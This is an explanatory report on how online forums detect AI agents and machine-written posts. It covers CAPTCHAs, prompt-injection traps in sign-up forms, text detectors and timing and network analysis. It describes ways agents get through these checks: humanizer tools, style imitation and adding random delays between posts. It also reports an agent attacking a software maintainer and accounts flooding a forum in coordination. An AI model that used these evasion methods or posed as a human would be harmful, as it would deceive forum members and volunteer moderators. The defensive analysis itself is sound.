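The harder versions covered five of the ten kinds and the process check covered eight, so the columns are not strictly comparable. On the eight kinds with a process check, Claude Opus 4.6 still fell from 88.0% to 23.8% when it had to make believable clicks and drags as well as answer correctly. Distorted text, the oldest kind, no longer stops these models, since on clean pages four of the five read it every time and the fifth almost every time.

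OpenClaw passed every live defence when running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the model's successor, Sonnet 4.6, solved only about a third of the simulated puzzles. The likely reason is that the live systems, at their default settings, were much easier to pass. Two of the three showed most visitors no puzzle, and the third only required an agent to recognise and click a button. A forum that installs a standard CAPTCHA resembles the live study more than the simulation.

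Success rates for a single puzzle also understate how many agents get through, because sites usually allow another try. If each attempt were independent, a model that solves 45% of puzzles would pass at least one of three about 83% of the time. Both studies used models from early 2026 or before, and newer ones have come out since, so the scores are better read as a minimum.

Tenner, on the other hand, reported that CAPTCHAs had stopped it at four Mastodon servers, at Substack and on most servers running Lemmy, software for independent link-sharing forums that resemble Reddit. It did not say why it failed, but there are two possible explanations. It wrote that a full browser would not fit in its server's two gigabytes of memory, which is also why it could not open Reddit's sign-up page. Its operator had also told it never to claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked, and ticking a box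 labelled "I'm not a robot" would arguably break that rule. An agent with more memory and no such rule would probably have got further.

Small forums can add a CAPTCHA easily. According to Mastodon's *Captcha* documentation page, its servers have been able to use hCaptcha since version 4.2. CAPTCHAs burden people who cannot see the puzzle, cannot use a mouse precisely, or run out of patience. Fayolle and colleagues warn that stacking several challenges, which stopped most of the tools they tested, may make a site much harder for real visitors to use. Checking the solving process has a similar drawback, because people who have a tremor or use a keyboard instead of a mouse do not produce the expected traces either.

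### Email and phone confirmation

The site emails the applicant a link or code, and using it proves that the applicant can read mail sent to that address. The site can also refuse a second account on the same address. These measures are meant to limit bulk sign-ups, on the assumption that collecting hundreds of addresses is too much trouble.

Email confirmation still stops crude scripts that invent addresses. It does little against AI agents, because many of them, like those on iLands, can send and receive email, and following a link in a message is about the simplest thing they do with it. Tenner said that it had set up a working email identity without a phone or a bank card, and that mail systems accepted six of the seven messages it sent.

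People usually fail the email check because the confirmation lands in a spam folder or the site mistakes a privacy-protecting forwarding address for a disposable one. If an applicant doesn't return, the forum cannot tell whether it was a person or a bot.

A phone number is harder to get in bulk because it normally costs money and comes from a company that keeps customer records. Phone confirmation therefore does more to slow someone who wants a thousand accounts, but it does little to stop an operator who wants one account and enters a personal number. It also excludes people without a phone of their own and, like an identity check, asks pseudonymous members to tie their account to something that identifies them. On a server such as Kingsbury's, where members discuss their sex lives, many would reasonably refuse.

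### The written application

Many small forums ask newcomers screening questions, and a moderator reads the answers. One template comes from *שאלון סינון חבר חדש* (roughly "new member screening questionnaire"), a thread on the support site of Discourse, a widely used forum program. It asks applicants why they want to join, which communities interest them and how they chose their username, and it tells them to copy a full sentence from a linked page. The moderator looks for interest in this particular forum and signs that a person made some effort.

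The questions work well against scripts that paste the same text everywhere. They also deter people who came only to cause trouble, which was the template's stated purpose. An LLM can handle all four, including the copying task, which tests only whether the applicant can open a link. A similar question failed to stop the mrfr account that Kingsbury describes in *The future of forums is lies, I guess*.

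The people at risk of being mistaken for bots are those who write briefly, formally or in a second language, and those who used a chatbot to polish a short, honest application, while other applicants lose time. When fediversereport posted that AI bots were overwhelming the application process on the fediverse, the network of independent servers that includes Mastodon and Lemmy, one reply suggested asking for handwritten letters.

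Reading applications also takes work, and volunteers do most of it on the fediverse. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, summarised a survey that IFTAS published in October 2026, covering more than 400 servers with about a third of all known fediverse accounts. Moderators' main challenges were automated spam campaigns and generative AI agents. Among servers with more than ten accounts, 58% relied entirely on volunteer moderators. In the past year, 27% of respondents had felt close to burnout because of their community duties, and another 14% had burned out. Sixty per cent wanted to hand bot and spam defence to a shared service.

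The survey records what moderators think they are facing, but they seldom know what software sent an application. The same caution applies to IFTAS's current heading for the bulk registrations of early September, "GenAI Agentic bulk account creation".

### Hidden instructions in the form

Some forums have started to put a trap for LLMs in the application itself. In the other email that Schneier published, a second self-described agent reported a survey of these traps on Lemmy. It said it had checked 497 live servers through a public interface that provides each server's application question. Of these, 477 responded and 257 required an application. Eight of the 257 applications (3.1%) contained an instruction not meant for people.

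The trap on lemmy.ml, the largest server in the survey, is a visible line at the end of the form that tells any bot to ignore everything above it and type the answer to 24 + 24. A person understands that the line is meant for bots and ignores it. A bot that passes the whole form to an LLM may answer only "48", which the moderator can reject at a glance.

This check works because an LLM receives its operator's instructions and the text of the form as one stream of words. Nothing firmly separates the words it should obey from the words it should only read, so a command in the form can override the operator's. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It is normally an attack, for example when someone plants text on a web page to make a visitor's agent reveal private data, but here the forum uses it to screen sign-ups.

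One of the eight servers writes its instruction in invisible characters, which an LLM can still read if it receives the form's raw text. The survey does not name this server, since publicity would ruin the test. The other seven print their traps on public forms. Only three of the eight ask for something that a script could check. On the other five, a moderator has to read the answer and notice the problem.

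The agent itself said that the technique catches only naive models. Companies that build agents have to train them not to trust commands found in web pages, because the owner's email and money are at stake. A model trained this way treats the line in the form much as a person does. The traps therefore become less effective as agents become safer for their owners, and the accounts they catch will increasingly come from old or cheap models. The survey agent, for example, read the traps, decoded the invisible one and explained them all to a security expert.

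*Prompt Injection Experiment*, a small test of instructions planted in a web page, also suggests that bots often don't follow such instructions. Of the 48 outside requests that reached the site, 11 carried the code of a planted instruction, and none of those supplied the other detail needed for full confirmation. Some of the 11 came from crawlers that Baidu and OpenAI use to collect pages, and a crawler may fetch an address simply because it appears in the text. Because collecting pages differs from filling in a form, the result is weak evidence of how often a sign-up trap would work.

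Nobody has published a count of what the Lemmy traps catch. The agent's survey measures how many forums set such traps. The agent applied to none of the servers, because it thought the question existed to prevent it from writing a paragraph as if the question were aimed at it. The survey's percentages follow from its totals, but nobody has yet repeated the count to confirm those totals. The email links to a tool and a dataset for doing so. By the agent's count, 67,110 of 530,509 users, about 13%, belong to a server with a trap, but 58,455 of them are on lemmy.ml alone.

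People can fail these tests too. Someone who pastes the form into a chatbot to translate it, then pastes the reply back, can fail in the same way as a bot. So can a literal-minded applicant who sees the sum and answers it to be safe. A server that wants no AI-written applications may intend to catch the chatbot user, but in a count of bot accounts that person is a false positive.

### Waiting before posting

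The last check begins after the account is created. New members may have to wait a few days before they can post, or earn enough reputation by replying to others before they can start a topic. The software tracks the account's age and activity. Forum operators expect spammers to want quick results and not stay around, and the delay gives moderators a chance to look at the account before it can do much damage.

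Tenner met this rule on lemmy.world, which deleted one of its posts and logged the reason that the account was under seven days old. A seven-day wait stops an agent with a 24-hour deadline. Other agents can wait at little expense, since a week's computing for the average iLands agent costs about $1.60, and less if the agent is idle. Many people join a forum to ask one urgent question, such as how to fix a computer that broke that morning. The wait may be much harder for them, and they tend to go elsewhere.

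Rules based on reputation can also change what bots post. In *Are you experiencing AI based spam?*, an undated thread on the Discourse support site, the administrator of a small forum reports that bland AI-written replies increased after the forum raised the reputation members needed to start a topic. The replies contained no obvious links and did not help answer the question, and the administrator thought bots were using them to build reputation. Accounts registered earlier but silent until then also began to post. The timing fits the administrator's explanation, but the forum was already in a wave of spam, so some of the increase might have come anyway. Staff had to check the forum every day, and two people looked at the hardest cases.

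A waiting period does not change the number of bots among new accounts, since they have already registered. It lowers their share among accounts that have posted, at least for the first few days, but their share among new accounts may rise if operators respond by registering accounts early and storing them. A waiting period also does not hold back hijacked accounts. Hof reported that a large number of these sent spam through the Mastodon server TechHub in October 2026. The moderators could not simply ban them all because they belonged to legitimate members.

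## Detecting machine-written posts

Moderators can check a new account's posts for signs of machine writing, but on a busy forum they can't keep doing this by eye. In 2025 a LessWrong moderator reported that the site was getting four or five LLM-written posts a day, that moderators had only a few minutes for each new user, and that the telltale style was harder to spot in newer models' writing. LessWrong and the EA Forum now use automated detectors for much of this work.

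### Scoring how predictable the words are

The older kind of detector uses one LLM to judge whether another LLM wrote a text. An LLM writes by giving every possible next word a probability, based on the words so far, and then picking one, usually a likely one. The detector runs the finished text through its own model, one word at a time, and notes the probability *p* that the model gave to each word that actually came next. It combines these into a single number, the perplexity:

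perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the model gives the four words of "Thanks, that fixed it" probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the writer replaces "it" with "Gerald", and the model gives that word a probability of 1/1,024, the perplexity rises to 16. The detector treats low perplexity as a sign that an LLM wrote the text.

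Perplexity is less reliable for posts about unusual subjects, which contain surprising words whoever wrote them. Binoculars, a free detector, corrects for this with two related models. It divides the passage's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions for the passage are under the other model.

A bigger weakness is that people also write predictable sentences. Some of these detectors flag the Declaration of Independence, which models can predict almost word for word because it appears so often in their training text. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller, more common vocabulary, which makes their sentences easier to predict. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes a test in which popular detectors labelled as AI-generated more than half of the essays that non-native speakers had written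 for the TOEFL, an English exam. The same detectors were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. After ChatGPT improved the word choices in the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged significantly fewer of them.

Free detectors still vary widely in how much text they flag. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing service between 2018 and 2022. Four that rely on simple word statistics each flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts, while Binoculars flagged almost none. Corrections by a human editor raised the share flagged by one detector from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered the share flagged by another from 16.7% to 7.6%. The researchers used default settings, so some detectors would do better with adjustment.

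Binoculars avoids falsely flagging human writing partly by missing a lot of machine-written text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested it and three other free detectors on scientific abstracts that LLMs had rewritten. Each detector missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model.

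### Learning from pairs of texts

The makers of a trained classifier don't choose a formula. They show a neural network a great many texts labelled human or AI, and it learns which features separate them. Pangram, which the EA Forum uses, is of this type. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) and *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) both outline its training, which goes roughly like this:

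1. Take a text by a person, such as a café review.
2. Have an LLM write a close match, with the same subject and format.
3. Train the network on both. Since they share a subject, it can't succeed by learning that café reviews are human, and has to pick up differences in the writing.
4. Run the network on more human texts, collect those it wrongly flags, have an LLM write matches for them, and train again.

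The last step concentrates the training on the people whom the detector would otherwise accuse.

According to *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the company's description of one version of its detector, the program needs at least 75 words and splits the text into windows, each with its own result. It then combines these results into a verdict on the whole document and an estimate of how much of it is AI-written. A score of 0.4 means that about 40% of the text looks machine-written, not that there is a 40% chance that the author used an LLM. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) warns that people often misread detectors' scores as degrees of certainty. It also points out that a plagiarism checker can show the copied source, while a detector gives an accused author no such evidence to check.

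### Choosing a threshold

A forum that uses a detector must choose how high a post's score has to be before it acts. A higher threshold protects more human authors but lets more machine text through. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest starting from a "policy cap", the highest rate of false accusations that an institution will accept. A forum that accepts one false accusation per 200 human-written posts could run the detector on 2,000 of its posts from before 2020 and choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than ten of them.

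Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram was the only detector they tested that could keep false positives to one in 200 human texts without losing accuracy. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text.

The exact threshold sometimes matters less than expected. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite published abstracts and scored both versions with Pangram. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the share of rewrites that Pangram missed only from 10.5% to 13.8%, while the share of unmodified abstracts it flagged stayed at about 15%. Some of the unmodified abstracts had probably been written with an LLM's help, so the 15% is not a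 false-positive rate.

### How Pangram did in tests

Besides Karr and colleagues, at least four groups tested Pangram in 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, collected 500-word passages by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write comparable ones. Nakajima and Mizuno used abstracts from the journal PNAS and rewrites of them by 23 versions of LLMs from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram on web pages from before 2022 and, separately, on machine text in several languages. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) combined 24 public collections of essays, reviews, news and fiction, with texts averaging 751 words. One of that paper's authors works for Pangram.

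| Test | Pangram version | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | 0 of 306 | 2.6% of abstracts written from the article |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 from a plain prompt, 30 of 297 imitating an author |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the LLM |
| Visokay and colleagues | 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 29% of non-English texts |
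| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | About 3% |

In total, Pangram flagged three of about 35,600 human texts as AI-generated. When it flags a long English text, an LLM very likely produced at least some of the wording. A negative result is much weaker evidence that a human wrote the text, because the share of AI-generated texts Pangram missed ranged from zero to four in five.

These human texts are mostly edited prose by practised writers, and none of the large tests used forum replies. The closest test was a small one in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), in which Pangram and GPTZero, a rival detector, made no errors on 200 human texts from a collection that includes Reddit posts. Even if all 200 came from Reddit, that result would still be compatible with a false positive rate of about 1.5%.

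Evidence on second-language writers is also thin. Park and colleagues didn't test Pangram. Pangram (2026) said that version 3.3 reduced false positives on non-native English, but gave no figure in its summary of changes. Turnitin, another detection company, responded to the TOEFL findings by saying that non-native speakers were at a significant disadvantage only in texts under 300 words. If that is right, they would still be at a disadvantage on forums, where most replies are shorter than that.

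Detectors often have a middle label for partly AI-written text, and error rates also depend on whether that label counts as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero rarely gave the full "AI" label to human essays, but that Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI. A forum that labels posts "partly AI-written" is therefore likely to wrongly flag more human posts than one that uses only the full "AI" label.

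Short posts are a problem for every method because they contain fewer clues. Many introductions and sign-up applications, such as the sentence or two required by Kingsbury's server, would not reach Pangram 3.1's minimum of 75 words. Accuracy also depends on language. Pangram has released a free model that might appeal to small forums, but Visokay and colleagues found that it caught only 36% of non-English machine text, against 71% for the paid version. The free model also flagged 28.5% of bilingual web pages from before 2022, perhaps because it reacted to page templates.

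### Why machine text gets through

Detectors can fail on new LLMs partly because those models write differently. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on each company's older models, then tested them on its next one. This usually worked well. But a detector trained on Meta's earlier models, which had caught over 99% of rewrites by Llama 4, caught only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a later Meta model. The failures coincided with large changes in vocabulary. Detectors also failed on older models, as those trained on OpenAI's newest models missed nearly everything by GPT-4.

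Detectors trained on many LLMs still make errors. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors together and flagged any text that at least one of them caught, they wrongly flagged about one in eight human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged fewer than 1%, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram 3.3.2, which Pangram retired on 30 September 2026, missed 79.8% of those rewrites. A forum therefore needs to know when its detector was last tested, and on which LLMs.

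Machine text is also harder to detect when it imitates a particular writer. Epoch AI gave each model five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, though it had caught every piece written from a plain prompt. It missed 25% of the scientific imitations but 4% of the imitations of bloggers, which are probably closer to forum posts. An AI agent can easily do the same on a forum, where it has many posts to imitate.

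Some operators use "humanizers", programs that reword machine text to evade detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran their rewritten abstracts through one called Undetectable AI, Pangram 3.2 missed more than 96% of them. Pangram 4 does better. The Decoder (2026) reported the company's claim that this version catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers. In a test reported in *IdeaLens* (2026), it caught 78.5% of 200 humanized documents, compared with 97.8% of a larger set of unhumanized documents from the same collection. The company's figure may be right for the humanizers it tested, but operators can use others.

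### General-purpose LLMs as detectors

Moderators could also ask a chatbot whether a post is machine-written. This used to work badly, but Desai and colleagues found that the newest models match Pangram. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and flagged only one of the 9,687 human ones. It could also give reasons and quote the passages that supported them, which would help a moderator handling an appeal.

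The chatbot is also cheaper. Checking 1,000 documents of average length costs $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1 at its standard price.

The drawback is that the same models can identify individual writers. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, using only the text of each comment and no web search. A moderator who asks a chatbot whether a pseudonymous post is human could also ask who wrote it. The method worked only for people with a lot of writing online, so it mainly puts long-standing members at risk.

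### The EA Forum's automatic labels

The EA Forum at first asked authors to disclose LLM use at the top of a post. On 3 July 2026 it switched to automatic labels based on Pangram scores. Its moderators said self-disclosure had failed because some people added a notice when they had used AI only for research or not at all. Others understated their AI use, opening a low-effort AI-generated post with a claim that they had substantially edited it and stood by it. The moderators had already been using Pangram privately to settle doubtful cases and found it "remarkably accurate".

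Over-disclosure made honest authors look worse than they were. One member complained of having to skip an opening sentence about copy-editing and feedback in many new posts, and blamed the default warning box for scaring people into disclosing everything. A detector that examines the finished text does not detect research or feedback if the author writes the words.

The moderators chose broad bands for the labels to avoid relying on Pangram being completely accurate, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would go unlabelled. This seems sensible, since detectors have trouble with mixed text. Authors can dispute a label with the moderators. They can also save a draft and see its label within seconds, which is fair to people worried about a false flag but lets anyone reword a post until the label disappears.

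The moderators described the policy as a "liberal" middle way between banning LLM text and leaving everything to votes. They decided against a ban because some writers find LLMs useful for expressing ideas and some readers don't mind. They worried that votes alone would not be enough, since many posts that looked worthwhile contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

Another member objected to basing the label on who wrote the words. An author who trusted an LLM's faulty research and retold it in their own words would not be labeled, while someone who checked every claim and went through many drafts with an LLM would be. This is a good objection to treating the label as a mark of quality. But another reader replied that talking to a person without an AI in between mattered for its own sake, and the label measures roughly the right thing for that purpose.

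### LessWrong and the argument from testimony

LessWrong's 2025 policy let established members use an LLM as a writing assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. They were also supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. In March 2026, LessWrong moderators admitted that the style rule had in practice amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on everyone else. A new policy that month ended the double standard and lowered the score at which the site automatically rejects a post.

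The moderators based the change on an essay called *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, which argues that readers care about the mind behind the words as well as the words. If someone writes "I was surprised by this result", readers learn something about that person's expectations and can ask why. The essay holds that LLM text has no such mind behind it, so nobody should share it as if a person had written it.

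The moderators adopted a weaker version of the argument, which requires only that somebody else produced the sentence, whether or not LLMs have minds. They compared this to plagiarism, which steals credit and also misinforms readers about what the author believes. An author who can't defend a confident claim because an LLM added it while tidying the paragraph has misled readers, even if the claim is true.

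One moderator partly disagreed, and was less concerned about false statements about the author's own experience than about people pasting in LLM text without judging whether it was interesting and worth a place in the conversation. In this moderator's view, anyone who publishes a sentence vouches for both. This moderator was also more worried than the others about damage to the site's culture, and wanted LLM text to look like a quotation so that nobody would mistake it for the body of the post. Another member of the team had tried to make the marked blocks for LLM text unobtrusive, and thought good writing would often include such text.

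An author who checks and endorses every sentence may satisfy the testimony argument but still bore readers. When one contributor proposed stating that he stood by his post as much as if he had written it himself, a moderator replied that people, including some with high reputations, were surprisingly bad at judging whether this was true. A second contributor, two-thirds of the way through a series built from dictation that Claude had tidied up, initially saw nothing wrong with the results. When he reread them, he found them "basically useless" and rewrote everything by hand.

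Second-language writers objected to LessWrong's 2025 policy. One, with a TOEFL score above 90, used LLMs to check grammar and technical terms and could not guarantee that the result wouldn't look AI-written. A moderator agreed that this was unfair but said the team had no time to investigate every author's reasons, which making exceptions would require. LessWrong now advises such authors to write in their own language and ask an LLM for a direct translation without embellishment, which usually doesn't trigger its detector.

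The 2025 rules for AI agents, which still apply, require an agent to have a human partner. An exception lets an agent post important secret information without one, but it is meant for unusual systems, such as one that exceeds the known frontier of AI or whose existence is not public. An ordinary commercial agent would probably not qualify, and the detector can't check whether it has a human partner.

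### Merit and the cost of reading

Some members of both sites think it shouldn't matter who wrote a post. A LessWrong commenter argued that the site should want a fully AI-generated post if it was as valuable as a human one, and could credit the model as the author. An EA Forum member who worked more than sixty hours a week said the choice was often between developing an idea with a chatbot and never publishing it. Another thought votes would deal with bad posts, because a post that is hard to assess gets few votes and hardly anyone sees it.

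The strongest reply is that machine-written posts can waste readers' time. An LLM can write a 2,500-word post in about a minute, but reading it takes about ten. If 20 people read it before deciding that it is empty, they have lost more than three hours on something that took the author almost no time. Votes don't prevent this, because somebody has to read the post before voting on it.

Readers can avoid machine-written posts by skipping unknown authors, but then sincere newcomers lose their audience. One regular EA Forum reader complained about this and wanted stricter rules so that they could keep reading new members' posts. LessWrong's moderators added that anyone who wants an LLM's view can ask for it directly, with a prompt of their choice, whereas human writing is scarce.

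A label at the top of a post helps a reader decide which of a dozen unknown posts to open. The merit argument doesn't help with that choice, though it is right about a post that somebody has already read and found useful. A label also burdens busy members less than a ban would, but readers who distrust LLM text will skip some good posts because of it.

### The same score for a person and a bot

The rules on both forums try to separate light LLM help from heavy use, but a detector's flag does little to distinguish a person who had an LLM polish their own draft from one who wrote nothing. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to improve the prose of human-written abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and the detector Pangram flagged 80% of the results. It flagged 97% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from the article alone.

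Pangram labels text "AI-assisted" once the AI editing passes a certain amount. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly identified the source of the ideas 90% of the time. A forum could use this to be more lenient with members who have an LLM correct a thoughtful post than with those who have it invent the post.

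Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not show whether a person or a program runs an account. A member might ask a chatbot for a post about heat pumps and paste in the answer, while an agent makes the same request of the same model and submits the answer itself. Only the agent's account is a bot account, but if the two answers were identical, no test of the text could identify which account was the bot. A detector would also miss a crude bot that reposts old comments by real people.

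## Detecting automation from behaviour and coordination

Two accounts that post the same chatbot answer can still behave differently. An agent may post at any hour, act in step with its operator's other accounts, and reply to hundreds of people who never reply to it. Moderators and researchers therefore look at the timing of a single account's activity, the similarity between accounts, and the network of who replies to or votes for whom. Most of this evidence builds up only after an account becomes active. Moderators can use it to catch a bot that passed the sign-up checks, but it reveals almost nothing about the many new members who never post.

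### The timing of one account

Accounts that act faster than a person could are the easiest to catch. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes eudaemon_0, an account on Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. It posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, and 48% of the gaps between them were shorter than five seconds. Some comments of more than 500 characters appeared milliseconds apart. High volume also points to software. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) counted 6,384 posts by one Moltbook author in 15 days, about 425 a day, but it did not check whether software ran the accounts and had no human forum for comparison.

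An agent that posts six times a day does nothing impossible, so the clue has to come from the spacing of its posts. People tend to post in clumps, such as three replies over lunch and then nothing until the next evening. A program on a timer spaces its posts evenly. The coefficient of variation measures the difference:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

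Suppose a steady account leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between its posts, and an erratic one leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Both average four hours, but the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.2 for the steady account and about 1.5 for the erratic one. Posts at completely random times would give a value close to 1.

### Heartbeats on Moltbook

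Every account on Moltbook was supposed to be an agent, so *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used this measure to distinguish agents that ran by themselves from those that a person was steering. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, as did MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, which its users call a heartbeat, and Moltbook's instructions set the interval at four hours or more. At each heartbeat, the agent reads the forum and decides whether to post. An owner can also tell the agent to post at any time, which makes its activity less regular.

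Li therefore classed agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided. The first version of the study, dated 7 February 2026, covered 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments from 22,020 agents. Five days later, Li published a revision with more data and a stricter method, and the results changed considerably.

| | 7 February | 12 February |
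|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Posts an agent needed to be classified | 3 | 5 |
| Agents classified | 7,807 of 22,020 | 9,838 of 55,932 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Undecided | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Part of the change comes from including agents with very short histories, which makes the population look more regular. An agent with three posts has only two gaps between them, and with two gaps the coefficient can't exceed about 1.4, however erratic the agent is. The revision also covered more days and stopped counting the times of comments, which agents often write in response to somebody else. Both versions left most agents unclassified because those agents had posted too little.

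### The 44-hour shutdown

Li had no list of agents known to be autonomous or steered, so the method was tested using a Moltbook outage. The security company Wiz had found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone, which also revealed that about 17,000 people owned its claimed 1.5 million agents. Moltbook went offline, for 44 hours by Li's account, and reset the agents' login credentials, so owners had to reconnect them by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were classified as human-influenced from their timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation of the method, since owners who were actively steering their agents would notice the restart sooner than those who had left theirs to run alone.

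The explanation is plausible, but the outage itself may have produced much of the difference. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with ten normal gaps and one 44-hour gap for the shutdown, would have a coefficient of about 1.5. It would count as human-influenced even if the only human action was logging it back in. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the outage gap. If that gap stayed in, many regular agents would look erratic as soon as they came back, and the first agents to come back would include many of them.

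The revision also contradicts itself. It repeats that human-influenced agents returned first, but reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and attributes this to agents on a heartbeat resuming before their owners did. The start and end times in the methods section make the outage about 68 hours long, but the introduction gives a start date one day later, which would make it 44. In the first version, owners with no followers on X were more common among erratic agents than among regular ones (28.5% against 18.3%), which seemed to support the method. That relationship disappeared with more data and the stricter rules. Li then named the shutdown as the main validation, and acknowledged that the study was done in a rush with AI coding tools and might contain errors.

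Li's best-known conclusion was that people, not autonomous agents, had started the stories that made Moltbook famous, such as a religion based on crustaceans. None of the six stories began with a clearly regular agent, but only four of the six originators could be classified. Only 15% of classified agents were regular, so four picked at random would include no regular one about half the time.

### Agents on other software

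The heartbeat is a setting in one program, OpenClaw, and the four-hour interval comes from one site's instructions, Moltbook's. An agent on other software might run continuously, or it might wake only when it gets an email or a mention, in which case its timing would depend on when people write to it. OpenClaw agents can also respond to mentions at once, outside the heartbeat. Even on Moltbook, bursts like eudaemon_0's comments would raise the coefficient, so a scale that treats irregular timing as human would misclassify some of the clearest automation.

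Li argues that the rhythm is hard to fake, because a person would have to post every four hours for days. This is true of people posing as agents, as they had reason to do on Moltbook. On an ordinary forum, an operator who wants an agent to pass for a person needs only to add a random delay between posts, which takes one line of code. A member who posts a crossword clue at eight every morning, however, has a coefficient near zero, as a scheduled agent would.

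A steady posting rhythm also doesn't show that an agent makes its own decisions. It means that nobody interrupted the agent, but its owner may still have told it exactly what to argue. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners on Moltbook set their agents' beliefs and posting rules in advance, in files like Rathbun's, and may leave them very little freedom.

For forums, the larger difficulty is the number of posts that timing analysis requires. Even with a minimum of five posts, Li could not classify 82% of Moltbook's authors. New forum members have even shorter posting histories, so timing can't be used to estimate what share of new accounts are bots.

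### Similarity between accounts

Li has stronger evidence of accounts acting together. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in the first version, or 32%. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, and the median time between their comments was 12 seconds. They usually commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, while other agents took 2.4 hours on average. Nearly all their comments were on posts with fewer than ten upvotes. Almost all of this happened on 5 February.

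Li concluded that one person controlled all four accounts. The 12-second gaps alone don't prove this, because comments from separate scripts that each respond to every new post would also arrive close together. It is harder to explain without a common operator why the four accounts flooded the site on the same day and then went quiet together. Their combined share of comments fell to 0.5% afterwards.

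The text of the comments gave no such clue. In the revision, Li found that each account's comments resembled one another less than an ordinary agent's did, and that the comments of any two accounts were no more alike than those of two ordinary agents. A moderator searching for copied messages would have missed the largest operation on the site. An operator can use an LLM to phrase the same remark differently for each account, but shared targets and schedules are harder to hide.

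Some similarities, such as shared names, are visible as soon as an account exists. Li grouped agents whose names differed only by a number or a common ending such as "bot", and found 6,823 of them, or 31%, in groups of three or more. The largest group had 167 agents called some variant of "coalition_node", which looks like one owner registering in bulk. Another group had 125 agents called "Gpt" with various endings, a name many owners could have chosen independently. The mushroom accounts on Reddit also had similar names, and most were probably people joining in a joke. A shared name is a good reason to check the accounts' links and network addresses, which is how administrators of Mastodon servers caught the mrfr accounts.

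### Who replies to and votes for whom

A forum can search for coordination more systematically by drawing a network. Each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts that do the same thing, such as vote for the same thread. Software then looks for groups with many more lines between their members than chance would produce. According to a review of 215 papers, *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), researchers commonly build these networks from shared links, identical posting times and shared retweets, and find the groups with the Louvain and Leiden algorithms.

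Suppose a forum has 1,000 new threads a month and each member votes on 20 of them. Two members who choose at random would have 20 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4 threads in common on average. If six accounts that joined in the same week have 15 threads in common, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Shared interests are a more likely one, because people who only read the chess board will vote on the same chess threads. A careful moderator would therefore compare the six with other members who read the same boards, give more weight to threads that few others voted on, and check whether the votes arrived within minutes of one another.

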